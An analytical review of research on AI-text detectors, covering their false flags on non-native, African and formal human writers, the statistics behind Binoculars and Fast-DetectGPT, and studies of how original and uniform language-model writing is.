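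Other retests still find a gap. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four openly available detectors on about 8,000 persuasive essays by American school students, half of them English-language learners. Both groups wrote for the same kind of assessment, which makes the comparison fairer than one between TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders. The paper reports recall but doesn't clearly define it for texts that are all human. If it means the share of human essays that a detector correctly labels as human, as the discussion implies, the best detector, Desklib, wrongly flagged 23 percent of the learners' essays and 15 percent of the others.

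The other three detectors also flagged learners' essays more often, by two to six percentage points. Two of them, E5-small and ZipPy, flagged more than three-quarters of the essays in each group on the same reading, so false flags overall would be a much bigger problem for their users than bias.

The largest retest, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), used 135,389 documents, all by non-native writers. They came from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English and employs one of the three researchers. Each document had two versions, the writer's original and a native-speaking editor's correction. The researchers ran both through 13 openly available detectors. If detectors penalised non-native English as such, the editing should have lowered the scores.

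Editing raised the share of documents that some detectors flagged and lowered it for others. Among documents from before ChatGPT, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent after editing. For MAGE, a classifier trained on text from many language models, it fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. Heavier editing generally went with larger shifts in the same directions. Park and colleagues suggest that editors make a text more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors based on word probabilities. Correcting mistakes is one obvious way to make a text more predictable.

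The 13 detectors had false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, but the extremes are weak evidence of bias or its absence. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the detector that uses average word probability, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. None of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested had a perplexity above about 27, though they used a different reference model. With such a high cut-off, the detector was bound to flag almost any competent prose, and it flagged 99.8 percent of the essays. Binoculars flagged 0.0 percent, but the test included no machine-written texts, so it can't show how many Binoculars would have caught at the same setting.

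The 93.1 percent for OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector is harder to attribute to a conversion invented by the researchers, because this classifier already produces a score from 0 to 1. Detectors of this kind failed in 2023, and this one still failed in 2026.

The table compares the main results. The figures for Basu and colleagues are based on the interpretation of recall given above, and those for Park and colleagues are for documents that predate ChatGPT.

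| Test | Detector | Non-native texts wrongly flagged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | average of seven | 61.2% | 5.2% of American eighth-graders' essays |
| Hans and colleagues | Binoculars | 0.33% | 0.33% after grammar correction |
| Basu and colleagues | Desklib | 23% | 15% of other students' essays |
| Basu and colleagues | RADAR | 37% | 35% of other students' essays |
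| Park and colleagues | RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% after native editing |
| Park and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% after native editing |
| Park and colleagues | MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% after native editing |

RADAR, a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing, flagged 37 percent of English learners' school essays and 88 percent of the documents from Wordvice, most of which were academic papers and application essays. Among the school essays, the rates for learners and native speakers differed by two percentage points. For this detector, the kind of document seems to matter far more than the writer's first language.

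A study of letters to a dermatology journal contrasts with the 2023 findings in a different way. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe their team's comparison of letters from three Asian countries with letters from the United States. Detectors classed 97 to 100 percent of the originals as human, according to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. After ChatGPT polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75 to 85 percent of them, regardless of the writers' language background.

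ChatGPT's editing made the TOEFL essays look more human but made these letters look more machine-written. The second result is what we would expect if detectors recognise ChatGPT's work. But ChatGPT was asked for richer word choice in the essays and better readability in the letters. Richer word choice makes a text less predictable, and better readability may make it more predictable. If so, a detector that recognises only generic writing would give both results. Du and Koga add that an American address is a poor guide to whether an author grew up speaking English. The same criticism applies to the conference abstracts that Liang and colleagues sorted by country.

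The large gap between learners and native writers found in 2023 therefore does not hold for detectors in general. Some newer detectors wrongly flag almost no learners' essays, though others still flag a quarter or more. The gap has also been much smaller when researchers compared learners with similar native writers. Most of these retests used free research tools, but the next dispute concerned a commercial detector.

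### The dispute over African English

In 2025 and 2026 the argument spread from learners to African writers educated in English. Olang' argued that ChatGPT writes like him, rather than the reverse. Kenyan schools preserved the formal English of the colonial administration, including "furthermore" and "moreover", balanced sentences and points in groups of three. Language models then learned a similar register from books, academic papers and legal documents. On this account, the resemblance is real, but people who treat it as proof of machine authorship are wrong about where it comes from.

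The Pan-African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (2026) extends the argument to Nigeria, Ghana and other former British colonies, where teachers also rewarded correctness and formal structure. It describes a hypothetical student who must master standard English to pass the TOEFL and is then suspected because her English is so controlled. The essay accepts that newer detectors may perform differently and that publishers may investigate deception. Its main demand is that no institution should act against anyone based on a detector score alone. The debate continued in November 2026, when Aromolaran (2026) asked in *Op-Ed* whether readers should care if African writers use AI.

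The evidence from 2023 gives this argument less support than it first appears to. Detectors flagged the TOEFL essays because their vocabulary was plain, and enriching it removed most of the flags. But in the Kenyan school compositions that Olang' describes, characters "trudged wearily" or "ambled nonchalantly" instead of walking. Such phrases should be less predictable than "walked", although a model may learn to predict "wearily" after "trudged", and a fixed essay structure may be predictable in other ways. Liang and colleagues did not test any of these possibilities.

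The Pan-African Review also cites a 2024 test in which ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence as 97.93 percent AI-generated. Models have probably memorised both the Declaration and the Constitution, so the rating is poor evidence about formal prose outside their training data.

If a formal education makes African writers sound like chatbots, a detector should flag their work from both before and after chatbots were in wide use. The writer Cremieux tested this by running 150 articles that the Pan-African Review had published before 2024 through Pangram. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that Pangram flagged none of them. The share of flagged articles then rose in 2024, and much more steeply in 2025 and 2026.

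Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 150 articles, but its false-positive rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of such articles, a sample of 150 would still produce no false positives about once in 20 times. At 5 percent, this would happen less than once in 2,000 times. If the test was fair, it rules out an error rate for articles of this kind as high as the one for TOEFL essays in 2023.

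The later rise in flags is harder to interpret. Schooling alone cannot explain it, because schooling across a continent did not change in two years. Wider use of chatbots would explain it, but writers could have used them for anything from translation or language editing to writing whole articles. The magazine may also have taken on new contributors or changed its subjects, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it. Without knowing independently how each article was written, the trend cannot show how many of the later flags were correct, and it is not evidence about any particular author.

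Whether the test was fair depends partly on Pangram's training data, which consists of texts labelled human or machine. If the old articles were among the human examples, Pangram may have classified them as human because it was trained on them with that label, and it could still flag new prose in the same style. The sharp difference between old and new articles would then reflect the contents of the training set.

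Cremieux asked Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, whether the company had trained the detector on articles from the Pan-African Review. Spero answered, "It was not." Whitcomb thinks Spero is unlikely to be lying. The denial is specific, which makes it more credible, but it comes from the company that makes the detector, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. It also doesn't rule out that copies of the articles reached the training set from other websites.

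Exposure to an old text during training can make a detector more or less likely to flag it as machine-written. Binoculars flags the Constitution because its underlying language models have been trained on it so often. A classifier trained on a text labelled "human" should become more likely to classify that text as human. To predict the result for an old article, one therefore has to know at which stage it entered the training data and with what label, not only that it was included.

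Whitcomb ran Pangram on two of his own science-fiction novels, each about 35,000 words long. He had written them years before ChatGPT and never released them, so they cannot have been in Pangram's training data. He also tested about 10,000 words of his recent, unpublished blog posts. Pangram flagged nothing. But the novels are fiction by one man, so they provide little evidence about how Pangram treats Kenyan or Nigerian formal prose.

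The 150 articles are good evidence that Pangram does not mistake edited African journalism for machine text, but they do not show how it would treat the kind of compositions Olang' learned to write. Testing Olang's claim would require texts that are formal in the way he describes and certain not to be in the detector's training data. School compositions handwritten before 2022 and never put online would meet both conditions once typed up.

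## An experiment on whether detectors score predictability

In May 2026 Smirnov examined the numbers a detector computes before it classifies a text, to test his claim that training mainly amplifies a measure of typicality that the language model already had. Liang and colleagues, in 2023, could only change the wording of essays and record how detectors classified them. Smirnov's experiments are the most direct evidence for the second objection.

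### Finding the typicality direction

The main detector in the study starts from ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million parameters that converts a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts that the model treats as similar have similar vectors.

Smirnov began with the unadjusted model, before any training on labelled texts. He measured how predictable each answer was to a separate reference model, using only human answers, and looked for the direction in which the vectors shift as predictability rises. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the predictable answers averaged (5, 2) and the unpredictable ones (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new text with the vector (3, 1) then has a typicality of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 3. The part of its vector along this direction is 3 × (0.8, 0.6), or (2.4, 1.8), which leaves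 a remainder of (0.6, −0.8) at right angles to it.

He also computed the direction from the average human vector to the average machine vector. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Machine texts therefore lay roughly where predictable human texts did, in a model that nobody had trained to tell machine text from human text. ELECTRA's original training may have helped, because it involved spotting words that a small language model had swapped into a text. But nine models trained only to predict the next word separated their own output from human text with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99.

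After training the detector, he split its vectors in the same way and tested each part on generators absent from the training data. The typicality part reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, and the remainder only 0.55 to 0.60. Most of what training added was useful only for detecting generators in the training data.

Another comparison gives a similar result. A simple formula fitted to turn the unadjusted model's vectors into a score reached 0.752 on unseen generators, while the fully trained detector reached 0.831. Guessing gives 0.5, so the formula achieved 76 percent of the detector's gain over guessing (0.252 of 0.331).

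With only 25 labelled texts of each kind, such a formula reached 0.893 on the unseen generators, beating a detector trained on about 30,000 samples. However, Smirnov's appendix describes a similar result as using labels from the target collection, so the 25 texts probably resembled the test material. The fully trained detector did not have this advantage, which makes the formula's higher score less impressive than it looks.

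### What sampling temperature does

To test whether typicality causes the verdicts, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the author the same. For machine text, the simplest way is to change the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a generator favours likely words. The generator raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The generator therefore chooses unlikely words more often at higher temperatures.

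Smirnov compared 90 high-temperature machine texts with 600 formal student essays by native English writers, controlling for length. The detector rated the median essay 99.5 percent likely to be AI and the median machine text 10.5 percent. A detector would make both mistakes if it scored how generic the writing was instead of recognising who wrote it. In another test, Smirnov took 100 machine texts that the detector had flagged and raised the temperature. The detector failed to flag 86 of the resulting texts.

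High temperature is an unusual way to make machine writing distinctive, because it can also make the writing incoherent. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used a small Llama model to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts at several temperatures. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

| Temperature | Perplexity of the machine texts | AUROC of Binoculars |
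|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 |

An AUROC near zero means Binoculars ranked almost every human text as more machine-like than almost every machine text. But the texts generated above a temperature of 1 were often nonsense, with grammatical errors and switches of language, so a teacher would not need software to notice them.

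Smirnov limits his claim to coherent text and notes that his detector flags machine text again at very high temperatures. The results on the 86 texts show that the detector responds to word choice, but not that it would classify a fluent, original essay by a machine as human.

A trained classifier can also learn to recognise improbable machine text. When Dubois and colleagues trained one on a mixture of settings, including high temperatures, it was at least 95 percent accurate at every setting. But its average accuracy fell to 72 percent when the researchers replaced the human test articles, which came from BBC News, with news articles from another collection. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise its own human examples rather than human writing in general.

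### Formality and corrected grammar

Predictable text is often formal, so a detector might respond to formality rather than predictability. Smirnov varied formality separately from temperature, which affects how predictable the text is, in 102 texts of similar length. In three detectors, predictability affected the score 2.6, 8.6 and 3.4 times as much as formality did.

The test on human writing used essays by non-native English speakers. Correcting the grammar without changing the content raised the AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as for fluent native writing. Editing newspaper articles that were already clean barely changed their scores, so editing alone does not seem to raise the score.

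Smirnov does not say whether a person or a language model corrected the essays. If a model did, the detector may have reacted partly to the words it chose. Detectors can be very sensitive to such edits. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GLTR, a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word, flagged 6.8 percent of purely human texts and 40.9 percent after GPT-4o had polished them to an extremely minor degree. The test on clean articles only partly rules out this explanation, because a model would have had little to change in them.

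Corrections by human editors avoid this problem, and they had mixed effects in the large retest by Park and colleagues. They lowered the average score from MAGE, a trained classifier like Smirnov's, by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Professional editing probably makes prose more typical. If so, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that trained detectors in general amplify typicality.

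### Equally typical texts by people and machines

Following the four-cell table in the first section, Smirnov compared equally generic human and machine texts by matching them on typicality. After matching, his detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to guessing, for unseen generators. It stayed at 0.99 on familiar data, where the human texts were *New York Times* articles.

The result for familiar data contradicts the strong form of the second objection. A detector trained on both the generator's text and the same kind of human text can separate equally typical texts almost perfectly. It must therefore use something besides typicality, which may be patterns specific to the generator or differences between the two sources. For generators not in the training data, detectors seem to rely mostly on typicality.

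However, the measure of typicality comes from inside the detector. Its correlation with the detector's score had a magnitude of 0.94 after controlling for length, so texts matched on typicality may also have nearly the same score. Matching would then almost inevitably produce an AUROC near 0.5, whatever the detector was measuring. But matching did not lower the AUROC on familiar data, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

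Smirnov got a different result when he matched the texts on perplexity under a separate model. The AUROC for unseen generators barely changed, at 0.83. He concludes that perplexity is a poor proxy for internal typicality, and warns against calling the detector a perplexity meter. A more sceptical reading is that the internal direction mixes predictability with other properties. On either reading, the experiment does not show that trained detectors simply flag low-perplexity text.

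Detection also did not fall to near guessing when he repeated the study with Chinese text and with computer code, because the detectors could recognise the unseen generators by several different cues. False positives were again more common on formal writing. A Chinese detector wrongly flagged 14.5 percent of human-written Wikipedia text, compared with 1.8 percent of informal human text.

### The missing denominator

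Smirnov blames the false positives on the half of the ideal test that raw predictability leaves out, the probability that a person writes the text. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test catches more machine texts at a given false-positive rate than one based on the ratio

Λ(x) = (probability that a machine writes x) / (probability that a person writes x)

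Suppose a machine writes a conventional sentence 4 times in a million and people write it 8 times in a million. The ratio of machine to human frequency is 0.5, which favours a human author. If the machine writes a stranger sentence once in a million and people write it once in ten million, the ratio is 10, which favours a machine. A detector that used only the machine's probability would rank the conventional sentence as more machine-like, because the machine writes it more often.

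Nobody knows the probability that people write a given text, so detectors must approximate it. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) shows that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT can both be understood as approximations of the ratio.

Binoculars divides a text's log perplexity by an expected value calculated from its two models. This helps when a prompt is unusual, as in the example of the astrophysicist capybara. Suppose a machine's text on an ordinary subject has a log perplexity of 2 and an expected value of 2.5, for a score of 0.8. The capybara prompt leads to stranger sentences, which raise the log perplexity to 3 and the expected value to 3.75. The score is still 0.8, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flags both texts. A person's text on an ordinary subject might also have a log perplexity of 3, but with an expected value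 of only 3, so it would score 1 and pass. Raw perplexity could not distinguish that text from the capybara story, because both have a log perplexity of 3.

**Fast-DetectGPT.** Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare each word with the alternatives in the same context. Their score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log probability of the actual words, μ is the average log probability of words drawn at random from the model's predictions at the same positions, and σ is the standard deviation of those draws.

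In a letter that ends "Yours sincerely", the model might give "sincerely" a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative 0.02. The word's log probability is then only 0.08 above average. Nearly everyone would write it, so it is weak evidence of who the author is. At another point, the model might give one word a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each. Choosing the most likely word there puts the log probability 0.42 above average, although that word is much less predictable than "sincerely". A writer who keeps making such choices gets a high score.

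In the original tests, machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. When the scoring model was also the generator, raw word probability averaged an AUROC of 0.87 across five older generators, and the normalised score averaged 0.99. The Fast-DetectGPT score remains in use as the main signal in *FIBER* (2026), which combines evidence from several detectors.

The score also depends on temperature. If the scoring model generated a text at a temperature of 1, with no other restriction on its word choices, the words in the text would be no more likely on average than the random alternatives, and the expected score would be zero. A text is expected to score well above zero only if its generator favours likely words more strongly than the scoring model does at that temperature.

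Smirnov checked whether normalisation protects formal writers. For each method, he calculated the chance that a formal human text looks more machine-like than an informal human text. A method with no bias towards either would score 0.5.

| Method | Chance that the formal text looks more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Average rank of each word | 0.907 |
| Share of words that were the model's first choice | 0.870 |
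| Raw predictability | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

Neither normalised method penalised formal prose. Fast-DetectGPT overcorrected, ranking the informal text as more machine-like about two-thirds of the time. Smirnov then restored the missing denominator gradually, and the preference for flagging formal writers fell from 0.78 to 0.51. This is good evidence for his explanation, at least for detectors that use word probabilities directly.

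Normalisation does not solve every problem. Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same ratio is also the best test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Binoculars was the strongest method they tried for that task. This is consistent with Binoculars flagging the Constitution, which models have nearly memorised, as machine-written.

A badly chosen threshold can also undo the benefit. In *Who Writes What* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3 percent of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7 percent at 0.95. Binoculars wrongly flagged no more than 0.07 percent at either threshold.

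### Whether any fix removes the harm

Smirnov argues that restoring the denominator, an apparent fix, makes detectors worse at catching unseen generators. At the same false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9 percent of texts from these generators, and a detector using ELECTRA's vectors caught 96.6 percent. He concludes that no training method, threshold or combination of detectors he tried protects formal writers without losing the ability to catch new generators.

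The size of the harm depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows how much formal human writing his ELECTRA detector flagged.

| How he set the threshold | Formal human writing flagged |
|---|---|
| The detector's default | 70% |
| To wrongly flag 1% of human texts in the reference collection | 40% |
| To catch 90% of machine text from familiar generators | 5.5% |
| To catch 90% of machine text from unseen generators | 69% |

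The last figure is for formal writing from a different collection. When the human and machine texts came from the same domain, the figure was only 13 percent. The harm is therefore greatest when both the generator and the kind of human writing are new to the detector.

He also tried to remove the typicality signal. When he erased the typicality direction from the model's vectors, detection of unseen generators held up, but the share of formal essays flagged rose by 10.7 percentage points. Training the detector to ignore typicality cut its AUROC on unseen generators from 0.76 to 0.16. Combining eight detectors did not help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

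A set of proofs supports these results by applying the total variation inequality to typicality alone. If the total variation distance between the typicality scores of formal human writing and machine text is 0.3, a detector that uses only typicality and catches 90 percent of machine texts must wrongly flag at least 60 percent of the formal human ones.

The weak point in Smirnov's argument is the assumption that the verdict depends on typicality alone. His measurements support it best on familiar data, where a single direction reproduced nearly all of the detector's performance. But his conclusion is about unseen generators, where the detector needed three to ten directions. The proofs also allow for a detector that uses other information and so can avoid wrongly flagging formal writers while still catching familiar generators.

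His survey of 56 public detectors found none that had both an AUROC above 0.85 on unseen generators and a score above 0.5 for fairness to formal writers. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the fairness threshold is arbitrary and one detector, Fakespot, narrowly missed it with a score of 0.4955 and an AUROC of 0.995.

Some of the remedies did work in part:

- Adding labelled formal essays to the training data reduced the share of such essays flagged from 68 to 42 percent at a threshold that caught 90 percent of unseen machine text. An aggressive version cut it to 14 percent, but the detector then flagged 80 percent of essays by English learners.
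- A few dozen labelled formal texts removed the bias from the simple formula fitted to an unadjusted model, at no cost to its detection of unseen generators. Again, other groups of writers could be worse off.
- A detector built on a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 61 percent of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. Raising the threshold reduced this to 16 percent while the detector still caught 90 percent of machine text, and to 5 percent if it caught 80 percent.

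The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a developer cannot protect formal writers by adjusting typicality alone. The developer also has to collect examples of their writing, and of writing by every other group the detector might wrongly flag instead. This is expensive but possible. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a detector whose developers searched a large collection of human writing for texts it wrongly flagged, then added those texts and machine-written counterparts to its training data. The retrained detector produced fewer false positives and caught more machine text.

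A detector can also catch text from a new generator without wrongly flagging many human passages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, left each of four generators out of the training data in turn. The detector still caught at least 94.4 percent of the missing generator's text at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1 percent of human passages. It had more trouble with generators built specifically for Kazakh, so success on one new generator does not guarantee success on another.

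### What the training data may explain

Smirnov trained his detectors mainly on HC3, a 2023 collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compiled HC3, taking 51,336 of its 58,546 English human answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, they describe ChatGPT's answers as typically formal and the human ones as more colloquial, with slang such as "LOL".

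A detector trained on such data could learn to associate formal writing with machines. It would then flag a student's essay because the human examples in its training data contained little formal prose, and training on a better collection might prevent this. Smirnov's test, which changed temperature and formality separately, is evidence against this explanation, but two of his other results support it. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of characters, without calculating word probabilities, also flagged 90 percent of *New York Times* articles. He also found that the directions corresponding to typicality, formality and capital letters, each identified separately, were closely aligned, so the direction he calls typicality could partly measure how carefully someone types.

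The collection also has a formatting flaw. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) found that many of the human answers, but not ChatGPT's, have a stray space before punctuation marks. On single sentences, a rule that looked only for a space before a full stop scored 82 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Smirnov does not say whether he removed the spaces.

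Smirnov's central premise, that machines now write more typically than professionals, may also depend on the generator and the measuring model. He found that 87 to 98 percent of texts from 2025 commercial models had lower perplexity than the median newspaper article. But in *DetectZoo* (2026), detection by raw word probability averaged 0.48 on news texts from six generators, and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.67. These scores appear to be AUROCs, in which case 0.48 would be no better than guessing. Smirnov's typicality direction, measured before training, also failed to separate the 2025 machine texts from *New York Times* articles.

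Most of the detectors he tested were open, and commercial developers report much lower false-positive rates for their products. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. But the abstracts were not labelled as human or AI-written, and some of the researchers may have used AI, so these figures cannot establish whether the products wrongly flag formal human prose.

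Smirnov accepts that typicality is the dominant influence on his detectors, but not the only one. They could still recognise machine authorship to some extent when human and machine texts were equally predictable.

### The writers at risk

His detectors wrongly flagged fluent, formal writers most often. At the default threshold, the ELECTRA detector flagged 33.5 percent of *New York Times* articles. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of familiar machine text, it flagged 8 percent of formal student essays and 7.1 percent of scientific papers, but only 0.8 percent of the newspaper articles and about 0.1 percent of essays by English learners. In the 2023 study, by contrast, learners received most of the false flags.

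Formal writers can find it hard to avoid being flagged as AI. To pass, a formal essay had to become more unusual than as many as 76 percent of human texts. On the strongest detectors, much of the formal writing could not pass and stay coherent.

Only readers could judge whether the flagged writing is boring. Correct grammar and a conventional structure make each word of a newspaper article more predictable, even when the news surprises readers.

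## Whether machine writing is less original, and whether expert readers rely on that

Smirnov's measure of typicality doesn't show whether a text's phrases have appeared before, or whether a reader would find them dull. Researchers have studied originality by searching the web for earlier uses of the phrases, and dullness by asking people to tell human and machine articles apart and explain their decisions.

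### Searching the web for earlier phrases

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured originality by trying to rebuild texts from fragments of existing web pages. Their Creativity Index is high when few of a text's word sequences appear in a collection of 900 million web documents.

The calculation starts with a minimum phrase length, L. A word is covered if it belongs to a sequence of at least L words that also occurs in the collection. The share of words that remain uncovered is the text's uniqueness at that length. The index is the sum of the uniqueness values for every L from 5 to 12, so it can't exceed 8:

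Creativity Index = uniqueness(5) + uniqueness(6) + … + uniqueness(12)

Suppose the only match for the 12-word sentence "At the end of the day the octopus paid for our lunch" is its first seven words. For another 12-word sentence, "At the end of the day we all want the same thing", suppose one web page contains the first eight words and another contains the last six.

| Minimum phrase length | Uniqueness of the octopus sentence | Uniqueness of the other sentence |
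|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 5/12 | 0 |
| 7 | 5/12 | 4/12 |
| 8 | 1 | 4/12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Creativity Index | 6.25 | 4.67 |

At a minimum length of 5 or 6 words, the two borrowed phrases cover the whole second sentence. At 7 or 8, only the eight-word phrase is long enough to count, which leaves four words uncovered.

The search program, DJ Search, does not need to look up every possible sequence separately, because a phrase can occur in the collection only if every shorter phrase inside it does too. It lengthens a phrase word by word until the match fails, then drops a word from the front and continues. This takes at most two lookups per word of text.

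If there is no exact match, the program can look for a near match. It pairs each meaningful word in one phrase with the word closest in meaning in the other phrase, then averages the similarities. "The huge dog crossed the road" would probably match "the enormous dog crossed the street".

### How far people and models differed

Lu and colleagues took passages from 100 books, 100 poems and 100 famous speeches. They gave five models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, opening sentences or lines from human works and asked them to continue. When only exact matches counted, the average index was 52 percent higher for human texts than for machine texts in novels, 31 percent higher in poems and 115 percent higher in speeches. For novels, the gap grew to about 103 percent when near matches counted too. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference.

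The comparison of novels is the most reliable, because the books appeared after the web collection's cut-off date. The poems and speeches were already online, so the researchers had to exclude pages that copied, quoted or cited them, or every famous speech would have scored zero. But those pages may also have contained ordinary phrases that would have counted as matches, so excluding them may have raised the human scores.

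The human texts were also mostly by professional writers and historical figures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some human writing is "mediocre, tedious and unoriginal", but they chose to compare models with good writers. Originality varied widely even among published novels. Of two popular novels for young adults, *The Hunger Games* scored 35 percent higher than *Twilight*.

Assistant training seems to account for part of the gap. The index of three models was 30 percent lower after training on human preferences. The drop was only 9 percent when near matches counted, which suggests that the training narrows a model's wording more than its content. This fits the earlier finding that detectors flag assistants more readily than base models.

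The index also worked as a detector without any training on labelled examples. Its AUROC was on average 30.2 percent higher than DetectGPT's. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, DetectGPT must have averaged no more than about 0.77 on these texts, so part of the margin reflects its weak performance. The index beat Ghostbuster, a trained classifier, on five of six kinds of text, with an average improvement of 3.5 percent.

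The news test was not a fair comparison either, because the human articles reported real news, while the models wrote articles to fit fake headlines from a different collection. Some of the difference in phrasing may therefore have come from the subject rather than the author.

### New phrases are not always good ones

A page of random words would score close to the maximum for phrase originality, so a high score does not mean that readers would find a text creative. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared phrase originality with creativity using 8,618 judgements by expert writers. The experts were more likely to judge an expression creative if its word sequences were rarer, but they judged only about 9 percent of the rarest quarter creative.

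*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores a text on both originality and quality. Asking models for more novel output made their writing slightly more original but slightly lower in quality.

A text can also be good but unoriginal. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) measured both properties automatically. Machine essays scored 0.998 out of 1 for quality, well above human essays, but their claims were more typical. Across the essays, higher quality was associated with less rare claims (correlation −0.67). A teacher who suspects polished writing may therefore be responding to a real difference, but would also suspect the students who write best.

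### Sameness among newer models

The web collection was too old for a fair test of GPT-4, which had been trained on later pages, so Lu and colleagues replaced it with text by three other language models. Human novels scored 30 percent higher than GPT-4's. This result shows that GPT-4's novels resembled the other models' text more than human novels did. It does not show that GPT-4 borrowed more from earlier human writing.

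Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied this sameness on a larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and converted the answers into vectors to compare their meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

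Some of the wording matched exactly across models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the similarity figures lacked a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, as when one model compares time to a river and another to a thief. They found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, so comparing against them makes 0.8 look remarkable.

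The effect is smaller after accounting for this criticism, but it remains. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs of answers with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. To find out whether models are more repetitive than people, researchers need human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect these from paid participants online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

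The models were somewhat less repetitive when the prompt asked for an unusual metaphor or told them to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest of these instructions, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Stories with the same kind of plot

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compare short stories written by humans and by language models. They had a language model infer a premise from each of 10,272 published human stories. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same premises. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it had subplots and how often it jumped in time.

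A classifier that used answers about narrative but not style scored 93.2 percent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine stories. Narrators explained the theme in 77 percent of machine stories and 52 percent of human ones. Subplots were absent from 79 percent of machine stories and 57 percent of human ones. Removing clichés and overwritten passages from 278 stories by Gemini lowered the score only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

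Binoculars, a predictability score, reached only 55.9 percent on the main test, so machine stories can be recognisably similar in plot even when such a score identifies them poorly. Classifiers trained directly on the wording did best, at 99.7 percent or more.

*StoryScope* also measured originality as a story's distance from the 25 stories most like it. The human version was the most unusual of the six for 57.8 percent of premises, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. This probably overstates the difference, because five-sixths of the collection was machine-written. A machine story therefore had far more stories of its own kind that it could resemble, including four based on the same premise.

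The human stories were also about a fifth more spread out around their own average. This compares many authors with one model at a time, so it does not show that individual human authors are more varied than a model. The comparison is still relevant to detection, because a detector has to distinguish many human writers from a few popular models.

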